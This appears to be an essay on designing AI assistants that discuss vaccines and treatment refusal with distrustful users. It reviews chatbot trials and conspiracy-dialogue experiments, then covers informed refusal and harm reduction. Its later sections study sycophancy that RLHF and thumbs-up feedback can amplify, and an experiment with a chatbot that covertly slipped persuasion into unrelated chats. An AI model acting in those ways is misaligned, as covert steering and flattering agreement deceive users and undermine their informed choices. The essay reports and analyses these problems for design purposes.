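| *Informational briefing followed by LLM-guided motivational interview increases MMR vaccination intent* | 180 hesitant parents | Four panels of information, then an MI chat | The same format, about car seats | Intention up 1.0 on a 7-point scale | Similar effect in a separate sample of 66 |

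### Chatbots against official leaflets

The parents in Sehgal's trial rated their likelihood of vaccinating within a year at 27 out of 100 on average, according to ReachMD's *LLM Chatbot Conversations and Parental HPV Vaccine Intentions in a Trial* (2026). Sehgal's team randomly assigned them to four groups. One got no message, and another read about 600 words of health material from their own government. The other two groups each talked to a version of GPT-4o whose instructions included the parent's main reason for not vaccinating. One version wrote in the model's usual style, while the other was more conversational and kept each message to three sentences.

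Unlike leaflets, the chatbots could answer a parent's own objection. Scheffler reports in *Testing AI Against Public Health's Existing Tools* that parents also spent more time with the chatbots than with the leaflets. Neither advantage seems to have helped. The more verbose chatbot did about as well as the leaflets at first, and the conversational one ended 5 points behind them. ReachMD reports that after 15 days the leaflets (d = 0.18) and the conversational chatbot (d = 0.11) still did better than no message. After 45 days only the leaflets still did better, by about 6 points.

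The larger American trial, from October 2025, had a similar result. GPT-4 Turbo raised intention by about 2 points more than the CDC brochure did, a difference that could be due to chance. The chatbot was more likely than the brochure to produce jumps of over 30 points, so conversation may suit a minority of people particularly well, but the researchers looked for this only after the trial. They also had another AI model check the chatbot's 15,559 claims, and it judged about 60 of them (0.4%) medically inaccurate.

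That trial also offers rare evidence on whether vaccine advice drives people away. Of those assigned to the vaccine chatbot, 11.9% dropped out, compared with 5.1% of those who chatted with the same model about an unrelated topic. Since both groups talked to an AI, the subject or the attempt to persuade probably put some people off. Among those given the brochure, 14.2% dropped out, so leaving wasn't a reaction to chatbots in particular. The main result held when the researchers assumed that everyone who left had kept their original intention. That assumption may be too generous, because people who quit in annoyance could have become less willing.

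A leaflet also works only if people read it. In TechTarget's *As vaccine hesitancy grows, can AI chatbots provide public health info?*, Sehgal asks whether every hesitant parent would spend three minutes on a CDC web page. A parent who thinks the CDC lied almost certainly wouldn't. Instead of linking to the agency, an assistant would do better to include information of the same quality in its reply, from sources this parent might accept.

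### Parents who already wanted the vaccine

The Chinese chatbot seems to have helped willing parents act, but there is little sign that it changed minds. Hou and colleagues randomly assigned 180 school classes in Shanghai and Anhui Province to the chatbot or to usual care. The chatbot drew on a database that covered vaccine safety and common rumours, as well as prices, clinics and how to make an appointment. Coordinators sent parents the link every four days.

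At the start, 74% of parents in the chatbot group were willing to vaccinate their daughters. Two weeks later 71% were, and the share had fallen by a similar amount in the comparison group. Confidence in the vaccine didn't differ significantly between the groups either. But 49% of parents in the chatbot group had asked a health professional about the vaccine, compared with 18% in the comparison group. The chatbot group had also become somewhat better at telling facts from rumours.

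The headline result, 7.1% against 1.8%, consists mostly of appointments that parents reported themselves. Official records confirmed 17 vaccinations in the chatbot group and one in the comparison group. *Digital tools to enhance adherence to cervical cancer prevention practices* cautions that the figure reflects intention and first bookings, not completed courses. But two weeks was a short time to get this vaccine. Parents had to pay for it themselves, and the imported version that many preferred cost $183 a dose and often had a waiting list of six months or more.

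The reminders may account for part of the effect, as Hou's team acknowledges. A parent who gets a message about HPV every four days may book an appointment without learning anything new. To separate the effect of the reminders from that of the chatbot, researchers would have to send the comparison group links to an ordinary web page just as often.

### Hesitant adults in Hong Kong and MMR parents in the US

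Participants in the Hong Kong trial were probably closer to distrustful users. Li and colleagues recruited adults who had refused Covid vaccines or had taken them only because a government, school or employer required them to. On average, they rated their trust in the Hong Kong government's vaccine information at about 40 out of 100. But 78% had already had three doses, so for most of them the trial was about attitudes to a further dose.

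Each week for five weeks, participants worked through an hour-long module, took a quiz and talked to the chatbot. One participant found the conversations long and repetitive. By the end, the average trust rating was 56 in this group and 44 in the comparison group. The chatbot may not explain the difference, because one module was about the government's own efforts during the pandemic. Three months later, the ratings were 47 and 45.

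Even the short-term gains are doubtful, because Li's team removed what they call the "30% top outliers" from the results. Outliers are normally a few extreme values, and removing people because of how they responded can undo the benefit of random assignment. In an invented example, seven of ten people in a chatbot group gain 1 point, three lose 4 points, and nobody in the comparison group changes. The chatbot group has lost half a point on average, but if the researchers discard the three losses as outliers, it appears to have gained a point.

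The gains in readiness and trust had p-values of 0.048 and 0.049, just under the usual cut-off of 0.05, so including a few more people might have made either result non-significant. Another problem is that the team's main supporting check left out people with missing data.

The MMR trial concerns the vaccine that the parent is refusing, and its effect on intention was large. It took place in August and September 2025, with parents who had rated their intention at 6 or lower on a scale from 1 to 7, which could include some who were nearly certain to vaccinate. Parents in the comparison group also read four panels and had a chat, so attention can't explain the difference. But their panels were about car seats, so reading the MMR panels alone might have made parents just as willing. That seems quite possible given how well leaflets did in the HPV trials.

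### Why the results differ

A chatbot's measured effect depends heavily on what it is compared with. In Sehgal's trial, the same conversations had a medium effect compared with no message and no clear advantage over a leaflet. "Comparing a chatbot to nothing isn't really a fair test," Sharath Chandra Guntuku, the senior author, says in Scheffler's article. *Investigating Placebos and Controls Used in Large Language Model–Based Chatbot Intervention Trials* describes weak comparisons as a common problem, with researchers often testing an engaging chatbot against minimal education. Neither the Chinese trial nor the MMR trial compared its chatbot with equally good written information.

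Time spent with the chatbot explains much less. Parents in China typically logged in once, and the median session lasted 2.9 minutes, about as long as the minimum in Sehgal's trial. Participants in the Hong Kong course were asked to spend up to five hours on it, but it had no significant effect on hesitancy, the trial's main outcome.

What people needed may matter more. In Sehgal's trial, intention to vaccinate rose but vaccination didn't. In China, bookings rose without an increase in willingness. A parent who already wants the HPV vaccine may need to know what it costs and where to get it, while one who puts the likelihood of vaccinating at 27 out of 100 first needs a reason to want it.

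Sehgal's finding on uptake is weaker than it sounds, because 45 days was probably too short to detect an effect. If the leaflets raised the chance of vaccination within a year by 6 percentage points, the same as the rise in stated likelihood, and the extra vaccinations were spread evenly over the year, fewer than one extra child in 100 would have been vaccinated by day 45. A trial with a few hundred parents in each group would easily miss a difference that small. However, ReachMD reports that parents were also no more likely to click a link for scheduling a vaccination, which they could have done immediately.

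*Designing for Adolescent Voice in Health Decisions* (2026) describes a trial that should measure uptake much better. The researchers plan to give an animated conversational character to some of 875 pairs of parents and children, then track HPV vaccination for 16 months. They have reported randomising 21 pairs so far.

These differences don't show what would happen with someone who thinks the medical profession is corrupt. Nothing in Sehgal's trial changed parents' scores on a short version of the Parent Attitudes about Childhood Vaccines survey, the closest the HPV trials came to measuring distrust. All three HPV trials used versions of GPT-4, which OpenAI has long since replaced. Newer models might do better, but they would still need to be compared with the leaflets.

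### Facts and rapport

Experiments on conspiracy theories give the best evidence on which part of a conversation changes a belief. In 2024, Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand reported that a dialogue with an AI could reduce people's belief in a conspiracy theory for at least two months. In *Just the Facts* (2026), they changed the dialogue one feature at a time to see which features mattered.

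Participants described a conspiracy theory they believed and gave their reasons. An AI model summarized this in a statement, and participants rated it from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true). They rated it again after talking to a model that argued against it. In the first experiment, 1,290 American adults talked to one of several versions of GPT-4.

| Version of the dialogue | Average fall in belief, in points |
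|---|---|
| Full dialogue | 10.9 |
| Model told to inform, not persuade | 11.6 |
| Replies about half as long | 13.8 |
| Presented as a debate | 11.9 |
| Participants told that the AI would try to change their minds | 9.1 |
| Model told to persuade without evidence or reasoning | 3.8 |

Only removing the evidence clearly weakened the effect. Without it, the model used analogies, stories and appeals to sympathy, such as asking people to think of the victims of 9/11. It was as warm as in the full dialogue, but warmth didn't make up for the missing facts. When Costello and colleagues told the model just to inform people, it did much less to build rapport but was about as persuasive as in the full dialogue. Belief also fell more in conversations with more evidence and more cited sources, but not in those with more rapport.

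In a second experiment with 903 people and a newer model, GPT-5.2, belief fell by 14.6 points after a dialogue, 11.8 after a single message written for each person, and only 1.4 after a chat about something else. The single message had an estimated 79% of the dialogue's effect, with a plausible range of 58% to 100%. This may help explain why leaflets did so well compared with vaccine chatbots, since a leaflet is also a single message full of facts.

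Across three experiments with 2,594 people, the technique worked even on those with fairly low trust in AI, who lowered their belief by about 11 points more than people who chatted about something else. People with more trust lowered theirs somewhat more. The effect was smaller among those who had heard counterarguments before and found them weak, as many committed opponents of vaccines probably have.

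Warmth may still make a smaller contribution, because these experiments could reliably detect only a loss of more than about half of the effect. They also measured belief and not behaviour. Parents in the 2014 MMR experiment became less willing to vaccinate even as they gave up the belief that the vaccine causes autism, and taking a frightened child for an injection is much harder than giving up a theory about the moon landing.

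Comparing conversations within a trial is a less reliable way to find out what works. If parents who discussed safety at length with a chatbot ended up less willing to vaccinate than other parents, the discussion might not be the cause. Parents who feared side effects would have raised safety more often and would probably have been less willing anyway. In China, 89% of the parents who used the chatbot asked about safety and side effects, so an assistant that avoided the subject would leave most of them without an answer.

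The same problem affects a finding that favours a warmer style. The Chinese chatbot had an "expert" voice and a gentler "nurse" voice. Among parents who tried the nurse voice, 9.6% vaccinated or booked, compared with 5.2% of those who used only the expert voice. But parents chose the voice themselves, and those who tried both may have been keener to vaccinate to begin with.

### Open and covert persuasion

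If an assistant covertly nudged users towards a vaccine in conversations about other things, that would be hard to reconcile with leaving the decision to them, and it probably wouldn't work well either. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) compared covert and open persuasion on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone.

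Researchers built a chatbot and had 3,160 American voters use it for a month. For the next eight weeks, some voters' chatbots argued against their views on basic income whenever the subject could come up naturally. The rest used an unmodified chatbot, and at the end some of them had one conversation with a chatbot that openly tried to change their minds.

Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, and the single open conversation moved it by 0.36. On a yes-or-no vote, those effects would be about 1 and 21 percentage points. Four in ten people in the covert group never encountered the argument, because the chatbot had no opening to raise it. Those who did encounter it still changed their opinions much less than people in the open conversation, perhaps because a passing remark contains far fewer facts. The effect of the open conversation was measured right afterward,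 so it may have faded.

Someone who asks a chatbot about vaccines raises the subject themselves, so the lack of openings wouldn't protect them. In an earlier part of the experiment, which is closer to this situation, Velez and colleagues paid people to discuss social media with the chatbot, instructed to present it either favourably or in a balanced way. The favourable version moved opinion by 0.17 standard deviations, of which 0.10 remained three weeks later. A quietly slanted answer can therefore shift opinion when the user has asked about the topic.

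People noticed the covert attempt to some extent, rating the chatbot slightly more biased than an unmodified one and being slightly less willing to recommend it or keep using it. They found the open conversation far more biased than a chat about an unrelated subject, by 1.28 standard deviations. A user who already suspects that money determines medical advice may react even more strongly to an assistant that argues at length for a vaccine.

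The open chatbot also made supporters of basic income less favourable to it and opponents more favourable. A model's persuasiveness is therefore not evidence that it is right, and a fluent argument against chemotherapy might be as persuasive as one for it.

### What a designer can use

A designer can reasonably put the evidence that addresses the user's objection into the assistant's first substantive reply, since one well-aimed message may produce most of the effect. What the designer cuts matters more than the length. In the conspiracy experiments, the model wrote about 590 words in the shorter dialogues, which did no worse than the longer ones because they kept most of the evidence and dropped much of the rapport. Sehgal's conversational chatbot wrote about 370 words and did worse than the leaflets. With the parent whose nephew stopped talking, the assistant could shorten its sympathy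 to a sentence, but it should keep the Danish study and the reason for the coincidence.

The assistant can also say openly that it is recommending the vaccine. Telling people about the AI's aim didn't clearly weaken the AI's effect on conspiracy beliefs, and a distrustful user who discovers a hidden aim has a new and justified grievance. If the parent starts to lean towards the shot, the assistant should help with practical matters, such as finding a clinic with an appointment outside working hours. One participant in Hong Kong said that a chatbot should contact the hospital and make appointments for elderly users.

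The trials don't show that a chatbot will get distrustful parents to vaccinate, or that it will do better than a health department's leaflets. They also don't settle how warm the assistant should be, because paid participants may read through a cold reply that would make a distrustful parent close the app. Warmth may matter mainly because it keeps distrustful users reading until they reach the evidence. Researchers could test this by letting such users leave whenever they like and counting how many stay.

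## When the user still refuses

Some users will refuse treatment however well the assistant explains the evidence. The assistant should then check that they understand what they are refusing and help make the refusal less dangerous. How long it keeps recommending the treatment should depend on how soon refusing could cause harm and who would be harmed.

### Informed refusal

In medical ethics, an informed refusal is turning down a recommended test or treatment while knowing what could happen as a result. Rena Truman died of cervical cancer at 30. Her doctor had recommended a Pap smear but hadn't told her what could happen without one. In 1980 the California Supreme Court ruled that doctors must tell patients the risks of refusing a test as well as the risks of having it.

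*Refusal of Medically Recommended Treatment During Pregnancy*, guidance from the American College of Obstetricians and Gynecologists, treats informed refusal as the counterpart of informed consent. Both require that the person can decide, has enough information and chooses freely.

People have capacity, the ability to decide, if they can understand the information, see that it applies to them, reason about it and state a choice. Distrust doesn't take this away. The man who calls chemotherapy a business can still follow an argument and say what he wants. An assistant can't assess capacity as a doctor would, but it may notice that a user's messages have become confused, or that a user with diabetes has mentioned very low blood sugar. It should then stop treating the refusal as a considered decision and urge the user to get help from someone nearby or call an ambulance.

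MDedge's *Ethical and medical considerations* lists what information about a treatment generally includes, which is what the treatment is, its risks and benefits, the alternatives, and the consequences of going without it. The consequences are the easiest part to leave out when a conversation turns tense. The assistant should state them in a sentence or two, even if the user has stopped asking questions.

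A user hasn't chosen freely if someone has coerced them. The pressure can come from a spouse or an online group as well as from a doctor. If a user writes "my husband won't allow it", the assistant should ask what they would choose themselves.

Doctors also record what they explained and what the patient decided, partly to protect themselves in court. But CRICO's *Guideline 2 Informed Consent*, from the insurer of Harvard's hospitals, advises obstetric teams to talk further with a patient who hasn't signed the consent form, including about trust. An assistant could offer the user a short note of what it recommended, what they decided and what might make them reconsider. The man with cancer could take the note to his oncologist. It shouldn't read like a waiver, and the assistant should ask before saving it, because a distrustful user may not want a company to keep a record of the refusal.

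### How often to return to the point

Doctors follow up more persistently when the stakes are higher. The Doctors Company's *Obstetrics and Gynecology Frequently Asked Patient Safety Questions*, advice from a malpractice insurer, suggests that one reminder may be enough for a routine screening test. If the patient has abnormal symptoms, the doctor has to keep following up until the patient has the test or the doctor documents an informed refusal. The table applies the same idea to an assistant. Its entries are judgements, since nobody seems to have tested how often a chatbot should repeat itself.

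| Situation | When to raise it again | What to say whatever the user's mood | What not to help with |
|---|---|---|---|
| A healthy adult declines a flu shot | Only if something changes, such as a pregnancy or a newborn at home | The shot lowers the risk of serious flu | Faking a vaccination record |
| An adult delays treatment for a curable cancer | Once in each later conversation about the cancer, and when a new symptom appears | Waiting can cost the chance of a cure, so ask the oncologist how long is safe | Planning herbs as a replacement for treatment |
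| Someone wants to stop a drug that is dangerous to stop | Each time they mention skipping or cutting doses | Don't stop suddenly, call the prescriber or a pharmacist today, and know which symptoms need an ambulance | Designing a schedule for stopping, or hiding it from doctors |
| A parent refuses a vaccine for a child | When the risk changes, as with a local outbreak or a trip abroad | What to do after exposure, and which symptoms need a hospital | A false exemption claim, or hiding the child's status from a clinic |
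| Someone may have a contagious disease and won't stay home | Whenever their plans would expose other people | Who could catch it, and to phone ahead before visiting a clinic | Evading a quarantine or concealing symptoms |

An assistant that can't remember earlier chats can't tell how often it has made a point. If a user says they have heard it all before, the assistant should believe them.

For the man with cancer, the length of the delay matters a great deal. In 2020 Timothy Hanna and colleagues combined studies of several cancers and found that each four-week delay in surgery was associated with a 6% to 8% higher risk of death. If the increases compound, a 24-week delay would raise the risk by roughly half. Taking a week to get a second opinion is usually reasonable, but putting off surgery for six months to try herbs is far more dangerous. His oncologist can estimate the risk of delay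 for his particular tumour.

Stopping a drug can kill much faster. Someone with type 1 diabetes who stops insulin can die within days, and suddenly stopping anti-seizure drugs, benzodiazepines or long-term steroid tablets can also be fatal. The hardest case is a user who says they will stop tonight with or without help. A gradual schedule would probably be safer than stopping all at once, which is an argument for providing one. But a safe schedule depends on the person's medical history and other drugs, which the assistant can't check. Bowen Wan's parents allege that ChatGPT designed a gradual schedule for her. The assistant should ask the user to stay on the prescribed dose until they have spoken to a pharmacist or another doctor, and offer to draft a message requesting that conversation. If the drug itself is causing a serious reaction, the user needs urgent medical help instead.

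### When the risk falls on a child or a stranger

A parent's refusal of treatment for a child deserves less deference than an adult's refusal of their own treatment, but it seldom justifies taking the decision away from the parent. Moorthy, Poomkudy and Walter (2024) argue in *On compromising with vaccine-hesitant families* that refusing vaccines generally doesn't meet the legal and ethical standards for overriding parents, which require something like a serious risk of imminent harm. Part of their reason is that vaccinated neighbours protect an unvaccinated child.

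That protection has become less reliable. The United States has lost its measles elimination status, and *The Return of Measles, Mumps, and Rubella* (Stone, 2026) describes the country's worst resurgence since 1991, with at least 15 deaths reported by states. *America's measles return leaves infants vulnerable* (Owens, 2026) points out that measles vaccines aren't available for babies under six months. Those babies therefore depend on other people not passing on the disease. The assistant can tell the parent this once, as a fact, without accusing them. It shouldn't threaten to report them.

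Virginia, Maryland and Washington, D.C. allow religious exemptions from school vaccine rules but not separate ones for personal beliefs, according to Montgomery (2026), in *D.C.-area parents seek "vaccine friendly" doctors as practices crack down*. An assistant can explain those rules to anyone who asks. But if a parent's only objection is a belief that the CDC lied, the assistant shouldn't write a letter claiming a religious one.

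### A later date, or one vaccine at a time

A delay does much less harm if the child eventually gets every dose. *Association of Diphtheria-Tetanus–Acellular Pertussis Vaccine Timeliness and Number of Doses* describes a study of about 298,000 children, in which those missing doses at seven months were 4.8 times as likely to get whooping cough over the next year as those vaccinated on time. Children who had received all three doses, but late, had no clear increase in risk (0.8 times the risk, 95% confidence interval 0.3 to 2.2). Only five of them fell ill, so the estimate is rough. The study also counted cases only from seven months, so it left out any child who caught whooping cough while waiting for an earlier dose.

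A postponed dose may come very late or not at all. In *Alternative Childhood Vaccination Schedules in Israel*, Sales, Cohen and colleagues (2026) studied what happened when parents asked for combined vaccines to be split. Such schedules made up less than 1% of vaccinations, but they were associated with delays and with incomplete protection in some groups of children. Parents who ask to split vaccines may already have been inclined to delay, so splitting may not have caused all of this.

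Late doses leave children unprotected for a while, even when nearly all of them eventually catch up. In the Jerusalem district, which has had repeated outbreaks, 95% of children in one group had received a first measles vaccine by age four, but only 58% had received it on time, according to *Timeliness and completeness of routine childhood vaccinations in young children*.

If the parent says "maybe when he's older", the assistant should ask for a date and suggest booking the appointment now. Suppose, to use an invented figure, that an unvaccinated child has a 1 in 100 chance of catching measles in a year, spread evenly over the months. Waiting three months would carry a risk of about 1 in 400, and never vaccinating would repeat that risk every three months. An outbreak nearby would make even a short wait much riskier.

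No separate measles shot is available in the United States, but this parent can still follow "one vaccine at a time" by getting the MMR by itself on one day and returning for other vaccines later. The MMR should usually come first while measles is spreading.

### Herbs beside treatment, and another clinician

If the man with cancer won't give up his herbs, the assistant should try to persuade him to take them alongside treatment and tell his oncologist. Foley, Steel and colleagues (2019), in *Disclosure of complementary medicine use to medical providers*, combined 14 studies and estimated that only 33% of people who use herbs and similar remedies tell their medical providers (95% confidence interval 24% to 43%). American cancer patients seem more open, since about 30% of those using complementary medicine in a 2012 survey hadn't told their doctor, according to *Complementary medicine use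 in US adults with a history of colorectal cancer*.

Some patients stay silent because they fear disapproval, but in the American survey the most common reasons were that the doctor hadn't asked and that patients didn't think the doctor needed to know. An assistant can address both by asking the user what he takes and how much, turning the answer into a list for his next appointment, and explaining that some herbs change how chemotherapy drugs work. That explanation should appeal to many patients. In *Disclosure of conventional and complementary medicine use to medical doctors*, the reason for disclosure that people with chronic conditions agreed with most strongly was wanting their doctor to understand their health fully, followed by worry about drug interactions.

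Another clinician may help when the refusal is about one doctor. The woman with pelvic pain might accept a specialist in endometriosis even if she won't go back to the five doctors she has seen. Refusing parents may be open to this too. In *Case Series of Vaccine Hesitancy Encountered at the Pediatric Emergency Department*, 56 of 78 hesitant families wanted to consult a specialist in childhood infections. These families were already in a hospital, so others may be less willing.

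Until she sees someone, the woman also needs to know when waiting is unsafe. If she has sudden severe pain, faints, or has pelvic pain and might be pregnant, she needs to go to an emergency department, even if she distrusts doctors.

### Whether second-best plans legitimise refusal

Critics of compromise say that unofficial schedules haven't been studied for safety, and that offering one suggests the standard schedule is only a matter of taste. This worry has grown since a presidential order endorsed spacing out shots, because a parent could take an assistant's offer of a delay as agreement with the order. Offering a compromise too early may also lead parents to delay a vaccine they would have accepted on time. *Strategies for Improving Vaccine Communication and Uptake* (O'Leary, Opel and colleagues), the AAP's 2024 guidance for pediatricians, advises clinicians to keep recommending vaccines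 after a first objection.

Moorthy and colleagues see compromise as harm reduction, the approach behind many services for people who use drugs. They describe an unvaccinated six-year-old whose parents thought the CDC was "bought" but had become open to the tetanus vaccine. Agreeing to give only that vaccine would protect him from tetanus and keep the family talking to a doctor. Moorthy and colleagues acknowledge that an altered schedule can validate false beliefs, so they want clinicians to correct those beliefs first and say the plan is a last resort.

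Much of this dispute is about when to offer a delayed vaccination. Suppose 100 parents object to the MMR at first. If the assistant keeps recommending it, 40 will accept it on time, and 20 of the other 60 would accept it three months late (all invented figures). Offering the delay at once might lead 20 of the 40 to wait longer than their children needed to. If the assistant waits until a parent has clearly refused, it can still reach the 20 whose children would otherwise go unvaccinated. O'Leary and colleagues similarly allow a different schedule after a reasonable discussion if it is the only way to get a child vaccinated.

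The assistant should also describe the plan honestly. It could say, "Getting it at 15 months is worse than getting it now, but much better than never," which is accurate and hard to mistake for approval.

### Practices that dismiss refusing families

Many pediatricians dismiss families who refuse vaccines, and an assistant could imitate them by refusing to discuss a child's health any further. The AAP advised against dismissing families solely for refusing vaccines in 2005, but by 2016 it called dismissal "an acceptable option", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025). In a 2019 survey, 51% of pediatricians said their office had a policy of dismissing families who refused. O'Leary and colleagues report that 37% often or always dismissed such families, up from 21% in 2013.

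Supporters of dismissal argue that parents who benefit from other people's vaccinations should accept the small burden themselves, and that unvaccinated children endanger others in the waiting room. They also think the threat of dismissal persuades some parents. In *Pediatricians often dismiss families over vaccine refusals, survey finds* (Becker's Hospital Review), 18% of pediatricians who had dismissed families said that parents often or always changed their minds after hearing of the policy. This figure is based on the doctors' impressions rather than a count of vaccinated children.

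Opponents reply that the child loses a doctor because of the parent's choice. *Challenging the 'acceptable option'* adds the public health argument that dismissal concentrates under-vaccinated children in the practices that still accept them. O'Leary and colleagues point out that nobody knows whether dismissal policies raise vaccination rates or where dismissed children go for care. They accept dismissal only if repeated attempts to reach agreement have failed and milder measures, such as a separate waiting room, aren't feasible.

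Michael Hopper, a pediatrician in Virginia, told Montgomery about a case that supports either side. His practice had dismissed a family whose two unvaccinated children later ended up in intensive care with measles after a trip abroad. Dismissing the family may have protected his other patients, but it evidently hadn't got the children vaccinated.

The argument that unvaccinated patients endanger others in the waiting room doesn't apply to an AI assistant. Withdrawing help would only threaten people who may have come to the chatbot because a clinic turned them away. *Parents' Experiences Discussing Pediatric Vaccination with Healthcare Providers* reports a survey of Canadian parents who used naturopathic care. Feeling pressured to vaccinate was associated with three times the odds of having an under-vaccinated child, and 28.3% said that discussing vaccines with their doctor had influenced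 them to seek naturopathic care. Parents who refuse vaccines naturally face more pressure, so the survey can't show that pressure caused the refusals.

### Limits on persuasion

The assistant should say openly that it recommends the treatment, but it shouldn't invent a personal bond. This rules out some lines that doctors can use honestly. O'Leary and colleagues suggest that clinicians mention their own families' vaccinations, and one of their sample lines begins "If he was my child". An assistant that said either would falsely imply that it has a family.

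A warning can be frightening and still be fair. Telling a parent how often measles kills gives them a risk to weigh. Describing a dying child as well adds no information, and a mother's story of her baby's near-fatal measles did no good in the 2014 MMR experiment.

When the user says "stop", the assistant should stop trying to persuade them. It can still give a short safety warning if the user later mentions a new danger. For example, a parent who has asked for no more arguments about the MMR vaccine would presumably still want to know that a child exposed to measles yesterday can benefit from the vaccine if they get it within the next two days.

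### Paternalism and abandonment

An assistant that keeps pressing a competent adult can be accused of paternalism, because it acts as if its judgement should replace theirs. But if it says "it's your decision" and changes the subject, it may be abandoning them. Sycophantic models seem more likely to change the subject, because doing so pleases the user and can look like respect.

The charge of paternalism is strongest when the assistant keeps pressing a healthy adult who declines a flu shot, because he knows the risk and bears most of it himself. With a man who has a curable cancer, never mentioning the time limit on treatment again would be a worse mistake than repeating it. The case of a parent who refuses care for a child is harder because the child hasn't refused anything, but pressing the parent further may not protect the child.

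Practical safety advice largely avoids this conflict. Telling someone which symptoms need a hospital doesn't interfere with their decision, and it gives them a way to limit the harm if that decision turns out badly. The advice could still annoy a user who wanted to drop the subject, so it should be short and shouldn't continue the argument.

### The last reply to the parent

Suppose the parent writes, "I've heard you out. We're not doing it. Please stop." The assistant might reply:

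> I'll stop making the case. I still recommend the MMR, but it's your decision. Here's something to save in case measles gets close. If he's exposed, it's important to call a clinic that day, even if he seems fine. The vaccine can still help within 72 hours, and for up to six days a doctor may be able to give him protective antibodies instead. The clinic can also tell you how long he needs to stay home, which is often three weeks or more. Measles usually starts with a high fever, cough, runny nose and red eyes, with a rash a few days later. If you suspect it, calling before you go in lets the staff keep him away from other patients. He needs to be seen that day if he won't drink, has far fewer wet diapers or seems to be getting worse. It's a 911 emergency if he's struggling to breathe, turns blue or gray, has a seizure or is hard to wake. You can come back any time, about this or anything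 else, without having to defend your decision first.

The assistant repeats its recommendation, in half a sentence, because leaving it out might suggest that the assistant had changed its mind. The advice to call ahead protects babies in the waiting room without accusing the parent of endangering them.

If the parent returns a month later because a child at the daycare has measles, the assistant should first ask when the exposure happened. It shouldn't mention that it had recommended the vaccine.

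## Training and testing an assistant for these conversations

Developers have to train a model to reply well to distrustful users and then test whether it does. Ordinary training partly works against this because it can reward agreeing with the user. But training the model to resist agreeing may also teach it to defend institutions that are in the wrong.

### How ratings teach a model to agree

Most assistants go through reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare two answers to the same message and pick the one they prefer. A second model, called a reward model, learns to predict their choices, and developers then adjust the assistant to give answers that the reward model scores highly.

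Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, traced sycophancy partly to the human preferences used to train assistants. In the comparisons they analysed, people were more likely to prefer an answer that matched the user's views. Both people and reward models sometimes preferred a well-written sycophantic answer to a correct one. All five assistants in the study were sycophantic.

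A slight preference among raters can have a large effect, as Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, show mathematically. In an invented example, a model agrees with a false claim in 20 of 100 answers and corrects it in 80, so the odds of agreement are 0.25. Raters who see one answer of each kind prefer the agreeing one 60% of the time, which is odds of 1.5. If all agreeing answers score alike, and so do all corrections, each unit of training pressure multiplies the odds of agreement by 1.5:

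- After one unit: 0.25 × 1.5 = 0.375, or 27% of answers
- After four units: 0.25 × 1.5⁴ = 1.27, or 56% of answers

If raters preferred the agreeing answer only 40% of the time, four units would instead cut agreement to about 5%.

Shapira's team tested whether public reward models score agreement with a user's mistake higher than correction. They took factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer, generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies to each, and scored the replies. Agreement scored higher on average for roughly 30% to 40% of the questions, so correction was favoured for most of them. When the researchers picked the highest-scoring of many replies, agreement became more common on the questions where it had scored higher and less common on the rest.

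The human preference for agreement may also be weaker than Sharma's findings suggest. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta, 2026) compared preferred and rejected answers in three public datasets. In one, the preferred answer was more agreeable 35.5% of the time and less agreeable 24.9% of the time. In another, the figures were 15.8% and 14.3%. Much of the difference came from cases where the user was right. But a model that mostly sees users who are right could still learn that agreeing is rewarded.

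Replacing human raters with an AI judge doesn't necessarily prevent sycophancy. Bhattacharjee's team asked a Claude model to write grading rules for values such as supportiveness, without mentioning sycophancy. The rules for "social harmony" rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". The team trained a small Llama model on rules for 20 such values, and separately on rules for their opposites. The model trained on the original values failed to challenge a claim that needed correcting in 39.9% of test answers, compared with 36.9% for the model trained on the opposites. The difference is modest, and the team had picked values likely to produce it. Results for 20 randomly chosen values went in both directions.

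### Why distrustful users' ratings would reward mirroring

A satisfaction score measures whether the user liked the answer, and a parent who writes "Tell me I'm right" will probably like an answer that agrees. In the invented example above, suppose distrustful raters prefer the agreeing answer 80% of the time instead of 60%. At those odds, 4 to 1, one unit of training would raise the share of answers that agree from 20% to 50%.

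Shapira and colleagues conjecture that the bias is worst when the person who wrote the message also rates the answers, as with thumbs-up buttons, because that person shares the misconception. The Meta data offer mixed support. On false moral or interpersonal claims, Chatbot Arena users, who vote on answers to their own messages, favoured the more agreeable answer by 23 percentage points. Annotators for Community Alignment, a dataset built to capture diverse values, slightly favoured the less agreeable one. But the two datasets differ in other ways, so the conjecture is still untested. Bhattacharjee's team also found a stronger preference for agreement when the user seemed closed to disagreement, as many distrustful users probably are.

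In a 2025 update to GPT-4o, OpenAI began using thumbs-up and thumbs-down data from ChatGPT as an extra reward signal, and the model became noticeably more flattering. OpenAI withdrew the update. The company said the new signal may have weakened the one that had been keeping sycophancy in check, according to techyes' *Openai chatgpt sycophancy update what went wrong*. Its automated tests and user trials had looked good, though some expert testers thought the model seemed "slightly off".

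Memory can have a similar effect without any new training. Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 models a one-paragraph description of the user before the user's message. Inappropriate agreement rose by an average of 7 percentage points, with increases ranging from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A description of somebody else made little difference. A stored note that the parent distrusts the CDC might therefore make the assistant more likely to echo the parent's views, so developers should test the assistant with and without such notes.

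### What OpenAI's and Anthropic's rules ask for

Both companies' published rules for their models forbid flattery. Under OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the facts in an answer shouldn't depend on how the user phrases the question. The model should act as a "firm sounding board" (quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI is thinking about a "grown-up mode"*). If a user's plan seems to conflict with their long-term goals, the model should point this out briefly and then respect their decision. On scientific questions, it should give more attention to views that reliable sources support. OpenAI updated the rules in August 2026, partly to clarify how models should handle false or unsupported premises, according to its *Model Release Notes* (2026).

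The January 2026 version of Anthropic's constitution for Claude asks the model to be "diplomatically honest, but not dishonestly diplomatic". It says Claude should generally lean towards a person's autonomy when a legal choice endangers only that person. Claude should also match its confidence to the evidence, even when this means disagreeing with official scientific or government bodies. A model that followed either company's rules could contradict the CDC's current page on vaccines and autism.

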